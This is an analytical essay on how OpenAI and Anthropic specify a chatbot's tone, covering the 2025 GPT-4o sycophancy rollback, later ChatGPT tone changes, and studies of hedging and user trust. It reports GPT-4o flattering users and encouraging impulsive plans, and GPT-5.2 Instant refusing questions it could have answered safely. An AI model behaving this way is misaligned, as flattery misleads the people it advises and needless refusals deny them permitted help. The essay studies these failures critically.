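The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance from that edition. The October 2025 edition is more informative about the voice, because it was in force, with few changes, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant. On most points of tone, that edition from OpenAI (2025) and the constitution by Askell and colleagues agree:

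| Subject | Model Spec, October 2025 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express it when it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior" | Convey neither more nor less confidence than Claude has |
| Caveats | "A concise disclaimer" on legal, medical and financial matters | Leave out needless caveats |
| Moralising | No "excessive qualifications" when a question has only one reasonable answer | No lectures when nobody asked for one |
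| Flattery | Act as "a firm sounding board" | No flattery and no white lies |
| Emotional support | Acknowledge feelings first, then suggest further help when appropriate | Give support, and help the person find other sources of it |

The difficulties begin when a single reply has to satisfy two of these instructions.

#### When a hedge is worth its cost

OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

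Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected scores are:

- confident answer: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- no answer: 0

The confident answer scores best when p is above 0.5, and saying nothing scores best when p is below 0.5, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident mistake loses 10 points instead of 2, the confident answer scores 12p − 10, which beats the hedged answer only when p is above 0.9. Hedging is then best when p is between 0.5 and 0.9.

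OpenAI gave only the ranking, so these values are invented. But its instruction to be more careful when the stakes are high amounts to penalizing confident mistakes more heavily in those cases. If a developer trained a model on evenly spaced scores, the model would learn to sound sure of every answer it gave. OpenAI guarded against this reading by adding that the ranking was no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty.

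In its examples, both needless hedging and unfounded confidence count as faults. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials. A correct answer that opens with "If I remember correctly" has a minor fault. When asked for the hash of "gremlin", which it has not memorised, the model should say it isn't sure. A model can meet both standards only if it can tell what it has memorised from what it is making up.

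#### Disclaimers, sympathy and praise

OpenAI's rules on disclaimers change with the subject. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the approved and rejected replies both disclaim financial advice. The approved reply also says that index funds suit most people better and offers to set out the case for and against the stock, while the rejected one only lists things to consider. OpenAI apparently objected to the lack of help, not the disclaimer. But when a user says they might kill themselves, one rejected reply begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one." In *DistressBench*, clinicians often wanted a model to state its limits in a crisis, so OpenAI's choice is open to dispute.

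The guidance on emotional support is also hard to apply consistently. The assistant should acknowledge the user's feelings, for which OpenAI supplied sample wording, without pretending to know what the user is going through. In another example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The rejected reply promises that she will. The approved reply declines to predict, says "I'm really sorry you're going through this", and imagines that the user feels uncertainty, guilt or even fear, none of which the user had mentioned. OpenAI wrote the example to illustrate its rule against white lies, and the approved reply is clearly better on that point. But its manner is close to the one OpenAI criticised four months later for making unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions.

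The rule against flattery also governs stance more than tone. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. OpenAI rejected a reply that praised the poem without mentioning that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply mentions this only after a paragraph of praise, then calls the departure "perfectly fine" and ends by calling the poem unique and evocative.

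On moral questions, OpenAI wanted the assistant to give relevant context without taking a side, except where there is no real ambiguity. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the assistant should say "Yes, of course they should!" Most personal questions are harder, and if a user who is losing interest in a partner asks whether to break up, it should say "Only you can decide what's right for you". This reply respects the user's freedom to choose, but someone who wanted a firm opinion could fairly call it evasive.

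Askell and colleagues address this problem by asking Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude can choose a compassionate way to put something, but should generally avoid being deliberately vague. They also let users tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Because the suggestion remains the default, some people will still receive it when they only wanted to talk.

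Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of principles. As The Decoder reported, the new one keeps rigid rules only for a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise explains the reasons behind the behavior Anthropic wants. Explanations should apply better than rules to unforeseen situations, but it is harder to check whether a model has followed them.

#### Rules against praise in system prompts

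Some of the plainest rules about tone are in system prompts, and Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps. In the prompt for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic told Claude to skip the flattery and not to begin a reply by calling a question or idea "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent" or anything else positive. This rule is easy to check, but it covers only the opening words, so a model can follow it and still endorse a bad plan later in the reply.

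OpenAI has tried to change the model's relationship to the user instead of the model's wording. According to TechRadar's *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*, one of OpenAI's persona instructions told the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient". Such an instruction could affect stance as well as tone, since an equal is freer to disagree.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

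The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the written rule had not been enough to prevent it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the episode as an example of a model failing to do so. It also quotes OpenAI's account of the causes, which included the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI blamed the ratings in combination with the update's changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

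A small example shows how dilution can do this. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points from a flattering reply, the thumbs add 0.5, and the thumbs have a weight of w in the total. Flattery then changes the reward by

−0.3(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8w − 0.3,

which is positive once w exceeds 0.375. Below that weight, training discourages flattery, and above it training encourages flattery, although neither signal has changed. The numbers are invented, but they show why a signal that seems harmless in small amounts can reverse a model's behavior when a developer increases its share.

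The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. Users' approval in a trial is much the same kind of evidence as a thumbs-up, so the trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy. OpenAI later said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the numbers looked good.

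### A cooler GPT-5 and the return of warmth

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model on 7 August 2025. OpenAI described it as less effusively agreeable, with fewer unnecessary emojis. The company also reported that it had reduced the sycophancy users complained about in April, with sycophantic replies in its tests falling from 14.5% to under 6%.

Many users found GPT-5 cold and curt, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. OpenAI had removed the older models from the menu, so at first nobody could go back. Within days it restored GPT-4o for paying customers. On 15 August it made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

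These were almost exactly the openings that Anthropic's system prompt had forbidden three months earlier. Both companies said they wanted to avoid flattery, but Anthropic considered "Good question" flattering, while OpenAI considered it friendly. OpenAI's test result doesn't show which company was right, because a phrase like this can annoy someone who reads it ten times a day even though it has little effect on whether a model agrees with false claims.

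GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November, and OpenAI called its Instant version "warmer by default". GPT-5.2 succeeded it a month later, so GPT-5.1 had little time to gain a reputation.

#### What went wrong with GPT-5.2 Instant

According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, Reddit users complained that GPT-5.2 Instant made them feel "infantilized" because it assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. The model told them to take a breath or stop spiralling, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Hall noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* that the formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

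OpenAI accepted much of this in March 2026. It said the model's tone could feel "cringe" and overbearing, and the model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely. But it did not say which change in training caused the tone.

OpenAI's October 2025 update for users in distress may be one source of phrases like "take a breath", though this is an inference from timing and wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the update's language as "supportive and grounding", and "take a breath" is a typical grounding phrase.

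Training for warmth could also have produced unwanted reassurance, even without the work on distress. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that feedback from people who missed that model's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The two explanations could both be true, and OpenAI would have to compare versions trained with and without each change to separate their effects.

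### GPT-5.3 Instant and later changes

OpenAI had tried to adjust GPT-5.2 Instant twice before replacing it. The sequence of changes in 2026 appears in its release notes, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces for the later months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's description of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone |
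| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, needless refusals and moralising preambles |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "If you want…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 29 October | GPT-6 in ChatGPT | More concise and less flattering |

OpenAI made the January change through the system prompt. Less than three weeks later it wanted a more measured tone, and three weeks after that it released a replacement. The shift from conversational to measured suggests that OpenAI was still looking for the right balance, although a reply can be both.

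In its March announcement, OpenAI wanted both fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". These aims can conflict, since a model that makes fewer flat statements may well hedge more. This could explain why GPT-5.3 Instant's reply about dating in San Francisco hedged more than its predecessor's, though OpenAI may have been referring only to dramatic lines such as "Stop. Take a breath."

The correction of 16 March concerned the habit of ending replies with a teaser, which OpenAI's own showcase replies had displayed thirteen days earlier. One about dating ended with a teaser, and another about baseball ended by offering to explain an "interesting signal" about the sport's future. Many of the Model Spec's approved examples end similarly. A model could have learned the habit from replies that OpenAI considered good.

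OpenAI also acknowledged that GPT-5.3 Instant could sound stilted or too literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Most of the public argument about ChatGPT's voice has been about English, so a correction that suits English speakers may do little for people who use it in other languages.

By October, eighteen months after the GPT-4o rollback, flattery was a problem again. The change to GPT-6 applied to Free and Go users and to people who weren't signed in. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, the main GPT-6 model stayed the same, and only the model that takes over after a customer reaches the message limit changed. Two people asking ChatGPT the same question could therefore get different default voices depending on what they paid.

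#### The Model Spec after October 2026

On the same day, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions can't cover every situation. The company also now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

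OpenAI's updated Model Spec dropped most of the earlier detailed style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should now adapt its style to users' preferences, while stronger defaults protect objectivity. Users can ask the model to argue from a particular viewpoint, but it should not adopt one merely because it predicts they would like it.

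The division between tone and stance is sensible, but it may be hard to maintain in a model's replies. Suppose someone's past conversations show that they respond well to warm, encouraging replies. The new rules allow the model to be warmer with that person but not more agreeable. Yet those conversations could have gone well because the model agreed with the person, and the record doesn't show whether warmth or agreement was the cause. The thumbs-up data of April 2025 had the same ambiguity.

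Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar in philosophy to the old but objected to some of the cuts. Earlier editions had whole sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious, and he argued that these had never been mere matters of style. His objection is relevant to the voice because OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, had described the default manner as warm, empathetic and helpful. Without such a description, the manner depends more on training data and on what the model infers about each user.

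The effect of the document's wording depends on how closely models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of this in March 2026, in which the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. In October, OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

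#### Anthropic and Google

Other companies have made similar promises. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it described the model's answers as concise and direct, "trading cliché and flattery for genuine insight". This is advertising, not a measurement, but it shows that by then a major company expected restraint to appeal to customers.

Anthropic was more open about the difficulty. In December 2025 it reported that its newest models were much less sycophantic than Claude Opus 4.1, but that some models often failed to recover when they took over conversations that had already gone wrong. Anthropic attributed the differences between its models partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. If that is right, a developer who makes a model friendlier may have to work harder to keep it honest, which would help explain why OpenAI kept returning to the same problem.

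### Overcorrection or different tastes

The history of ChatGPT's tone looks at first like a series of overcorrections. GPT-4o flattered people, so OpenAI made GPT-5 cooler. Users found GPT-5 cold, so OpenAI made its successors warmer, and by early 2026 users were complaining of unwanted reassurance.

But the same history could arise if OpenAI never overshot and its users simply wanted different things. Imagine that people's ideal level of warmth is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that anyone complains if the default is more than 3 points from their own ideal:

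| Default warmth | Find it too warm | Find it too cold | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 40% | 40% |

When the company lowers the default from 7 to 3, complaints that it is too high stop, and an equal number arrive from people who find it too low. No other default in this range would have done better, even though the company seems to have overcorrected. This result depends on how tastes are distributed. If most people's ideals were near the middle, a moderate default would reduce complaints.

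Some evidence suggests that users have different tastes. While people on Reddit were objecting to GPT-5.2's soothing manner, others were still choosing GPT-4o for its warmth, until OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, because only paying customers could select the model, but it suggests that the loudest complaints came from a small minority. Users disagree about flattery too. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

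At least one episode, OpenAI's April 2025 update, is still better described as an overcorrection. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and called it a mistake. Encouraging impulsive decisions is a fault even if some users enjoy it.

Both explanations also treat warmth as a single quantity, which doesn't fit GPT-5.2 very well. Its critics objected to the model guessing at feelings they didn't have and then trying to manage them. Someone who missed GPT-4o's enthusiasm might have disliked "take a breath" as much as anyone. On this reading, part of the problem was that the model judged poorly when to offer sympathy, and making every reply a little cooler would not have solved it.

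To choose between these explanations, a company would need to have the same people rate several versions of a model in both ordinary and emotional conversations. The ratings would suggest that OpenAI overshot if the same people rejected GPT-4o as gushing and GPT-5 as cold, and that tastes differ if different people rejected each. Public complaints aren't enough to tell, because different people may have posted about each version.

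### Letting users choose

OpenAI handles differences in taste mainly by letting users adjust the assistant's personality. It launched GPT-5 with four presets (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd) and expanded the range with GPT-5.1. By January 2026 users could pick a base style and separately adjust traits such as warmth and emoji use. In the example above, if everyone set the level they wanted, complaints about warmth would fall from 40% to zero.

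Real settings can't do as much, because many people never open the menu and so get the default voice. A fixed setting also can't adjust to what one person needs at different times. Someone may want a blunt answer about a spreadsheet at noon and kindness about a bereavement in the evening, and a single level of warmth won't suit both. OpenAI's October 2026 guidance on context and memory is partly an attempt to solve this by having the model judge which manner suits the moment, though a wrong guess can be irritating, as GPT-5.2 showed.

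Letting users choose a tone is also a weaker answer when the setting changes the model's stance too. Users can reasonably decide how many emojis they want, but if a "friendly" setting also makes a model less willing to point out mistakes, a user who chose it for the pleasant manner has unknowingly accepted worse advice. A developer can check for this by asking the same factual questions and submitting the same flawed plans under every setting, then comparing what the replies assert.

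## How hedging affects trust, reliance and accuracy

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to express doubt when an answer may well be wrong. This helps users only if hedges appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

### When a hedge is informative

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them (20%) wrong. It might hedge selectively, on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, or it might hedge 90% of both:

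| | Selective hedging | Blanket hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 80 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 120/200 = 60% | 180/900 = 20% |
| Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong | 80/800 = 10% | 20/100 = 20% |

When an assistant hedges selectively, a hedged answer is three times as likely to be wrong as the average answer, and an unhedged one is half as likely. With blanket hedging, the chance of error is 20% whether or not an answer is hedged, so the user learns nothing from the hedge. Users likewise learn nothing from a disclaimer attached to every answer.

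The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds of error given a hedge = odds of error × P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | right).

In this example, 200 answers are wrong and 800 are right, so the odds of error are 0.25, or a 20% chance. If the assistant hedges selectively, on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the odds that a hedged answer is wrong are six times higher, at 1.5, or a 60% chance. If it hedges every answer, the chance that a hedged answer is wrong stays at 20%.

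Selective hedging helps most when users have limited time to check answers. A user who can check only 200 answers will find 120 of the 200 errors by checking the ones that a selective assistant hedged. If the assistant hedges nearly everything, checking 200 hedged answers will find only about 40 errors, the same as checking 200 at random.

### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

A model may fail to hedge a wrong answer because it has no sign that the answer is doubtful, or because its wording doesn't reflect the signs it has. Researchers call wording faithful when it matches the model's confidence.

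Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, they had it answer the same question 20 more times and calculated how consistently the new answers supported the claim. Another model then rated how decisively the original reply stated the claim. For a reply with N claims A₁ to A_N, the score is

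F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness(Aₙ) − confidence(Aₙ)|,

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 while its confidence averages 0.5.

Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Many of their replies contained no hedges, even when a model gave different answers to the same question. With the best of four short instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. Longer instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting replies in 83% of comparisons.

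The scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that stated every claim with the same middling confidence would score 0.75 by the same formula, higher than any model averaged with the short instructions. Blanket hedging can therefore do well on this measure.

Only two of the 16 models showed a statistically significant tendency to sound less decisive on the sets of questions where they were less confident. One was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (correlation 0.65). The other was a version of Tülu 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training (0.40). After preference training, Tülu's correlation was −0.08. This suggests that preference training can weaken the link between a model's confidence and its wording, as well as make hedges rarer. But the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B showed no clear link, so base models do not reliably have one.

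#### Whether a model has its own meaning for "perhaps"

Models might use hedges consistently but with different meanings than people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was about 80% confident, a user could learn to interpret the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences containing a given phrase, and used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences.

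For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set. The same phrase may therefore reflect quite different levels of confidence when GPT-5 answers a trivia question and when it answers a maths problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence also differed little from phrase to phrase, so there was less variation to predict.

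Most models' phrases kept roughly the same ranking from one set of questions to another. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A hedge from these models may be a useful warning, but readers can learn little from how strong it is.

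People pay attention to how strongly an AI expresses confidence. In the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on the AI agent 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of the time after "I'm quite sure it's". Users may be inferring a difference in confidence from wording that doesn't reflect one in the model.

#### Whether hedges predict mistakes

Even a hedge that faithfully reflects a model's confidence may not predict errors, because a model can be confidently wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well wording separates right answers from wrong ones. They collected people's ratings of how confident various phrases sound, trained a small model to imitate those ratings, and used it to score how confident other models' answers sound.

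Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Blanket hedging in the worked example would score 0.5, the same as guessing, and selective hedging would score 0.75. In the table, the first figure is for a model's default wording and the second is for the same model after an instruction to hedge when unsure:

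| Model | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.71 |

All three sets contain short factual questions, and a refusal to answer counted as zero confidence. Most default scores are closer to blanket hedging than selective hedging. The instruction helped in every case, so part of the problem is how models habitually write. GPT-5 mini scored 0.79 on PopQA when it had to state its confidence as a number, compared with 0.67 for its hedges, so it could evidently give information about its reliability that its ordinary wording left out.

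### What users conclude from a model's wording

A hedge can affect how much users trust the assistant, whether they rely on its answer, and whether their final decision is right. These outcomes often don't change together. A user may trust a hedged answer less but still use it because they have nothing better. Users may also reject more answers without becoming more accurate, if some of the answers they reject are right.

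*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied trust by asking 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only about 50–63% of the time.

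In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants' estimates did, scoring 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.59 to 0.60 on the measure that Tao and colleagues used. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic did not judge the answers significantly better.

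In the second experiment, the other 179 participants saw answers in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The wording strongly affected their estimates, in the expected order. Participants also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and the least in a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (0.54) than with bare statements (0.57). The length of a long, hedged reply may therefore offset some of the hedge's effect by making the answer seem more reliable.

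Steyvers and colleagues simulated well-matched hedges by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used an assistant whose hedges always matched its confidence.

In the multiple-choice part, participants also gave their own answers. The matched hedges did not make these answers more accurate, even though they improved participants' judgement. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Participants who recognised a doubtful answer usually could not find a better one, because the questions were hard and most participants had no expertise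 in them.

### A medical search experiment with random hedges

For *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group got no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions.

One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. It was either in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems". The estimated averages were:

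| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

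The first-person group agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers, was less willing to use it and made more accurate decisions than the group that saw no hedges. All four differences were statistically significant. A second measure of trust, belief in the system's general trustworthiness, hardly changed. The impersonal group did not differ significantly from the group that saw no hedges on any measure.

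The evidence that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't is weaker than it seems. The two hedged groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the system. When hedged and unhedged answers were compared within each group, the impersonal hedges had the larger effect. Participants in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, and the difference was not significant.

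This may be because participants took "I'm not sure" as information about the system and "It's not clear" as information about the question. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. If this explanation is right, a first-person hedge could make people warier of the system's other answers too, while an impersonal hedge would mostly affect the answer it accompanies.

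#### Why random hedges improved decisions

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. By the reasoning in the worked example, the hedges carried no information, yet participants who saw first-person hedges made better decisions.

Hedging likely helped because the AI was wrong half the time and participants relied on it too much. Anything that made them check more would have helped. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones.

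An assistant that is usually right would gain less. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared participants' accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised the share of right decisions from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered the share from 92.2% to 89.2%. A randomly placed hedge thus gains 8.4 percentage points on wrong answers and loses 3.0 on right ones. It improves decisions overall only if the AI is wrong more than

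3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4) ≈ 26%

of the time. The impersonal hedges gained 15.2 points and lost 11.7, so the threshold for them is about 43%.

Applying these effects to the 1,000 answers in the worked example, where 20% are wrong, gives the following changes in right decisions compared with no hedging:

| | Selective hedging | Blanket hedging |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | about 8 more | about 6 fewer |
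| Impersonal hedges | about 9 more | about 57 fewer |

These figures are rough, because the underlying estimates are imprecise and people who saw a hedge on nine answers in ten might start to ignore it. But the figures show why a finding that hedges helped with an unreliable AI doesn't justify adding hedges to a reliable one.

Even the first-person group did slightly worse than the group without AI, which was right 74.2% of the time. The hedges offset most of the harm from the AI's bad advice, and they could hardly have done more because the AI was right only half the time.

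Tao and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' experiment, along with a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results support only the claim about accuracy. The hedges in their experiment were not reliable, and the first-person ones made people less willing to use the system.

### Labels, scores and highlighted words

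An assistant can also show uncertainty outside its sentences. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a design much like Kim and colleagues', with 192 participants, eight hard medical questions and an AI that was right on half of them. All participants read the same AI answers. One group saw nothing else, and the other three saw the AI's uncertainty in different forms:

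- **Whole answer.** A bar gave a single uncertainty score for the reply.
- **Reasoning steps.** A diagram gave a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.
- **Single words.** Red shading marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them.

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
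| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed participants' confidence in the AI or the accuracy of their decisions. Shading single words made participants agree with the AI significantly more often. The other two displays made participants significantly less sure of their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI.

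The diagram of reasoning steps, which was meant to encourage caution and checking, also reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked on the AI's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised all the key information.

The shading may have increased agreement because it is based on each word's probability, which reflects how predictable the word was rather than whether the claim is true. A false sentence made of predictable words would have little shading, and a reader could take that as a sign that it is true. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that models' uncertainty estimates often remain overconfident when the answers are wrong, which would limit any display based on them.

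#### A larger test with simple labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger but simpler experiment. They showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons together with confident or hedged wording, or nothing extra.

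Participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62, so they considered an answer fairly accurate even when the indicator showed low confidence. They were no better at noticing mistakes, rating right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment had a larger effect than the labels in Warren and colleagues'. A first-person hedge lowered participants' confidence in an answer by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and an impersonal one lowered it by 0.30. Hedges at the start of a sentence may be harder to overlook than labels underneath. The tasks also differed. Kim and colleagues' participants had to decide on their own answer, while Warren and colleagues' participants only rated someone else's conversation.

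Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. Once they knew, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, and correctness mattered far more than anything else. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell furthest when the chatbot had been confidently wrong. Hedging a doubtful answer may therefore protect an assistant's reputation when the user later learns it was wrong, though in ordinary use people often never find out.

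Warren and colleagues also conducted eight interviews, which help explain why confidence indicators have such modest effects. Some participants took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A confidence label could make someone who believes this less careful.

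### Checking in real conversations

All of these experiments gave people set questions and told them to judge or use the answers. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied people who had their own reasons for asking. They took 489,283 pairs, each made up of an assistant's reply and the user's next message, from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.

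An AI model sorted these users' messages into three kinds: accepting (carrying on without visible objection), checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), and challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time.

Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after replies that expressed uncertainty (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%), adjusting for the topic, the length of the reply, the chatbot and several other factors. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 11 per 100 after a hedge. The ratio of challenging to accepting was only 4% higher.

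In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users checked hedged replies more often (up 8%) and challenged them less often (down 14%). A user who reads "this might be a driver problem" may ask how to confirm it, while one who gets an unhedged diagnosis is more likely to dispute it.

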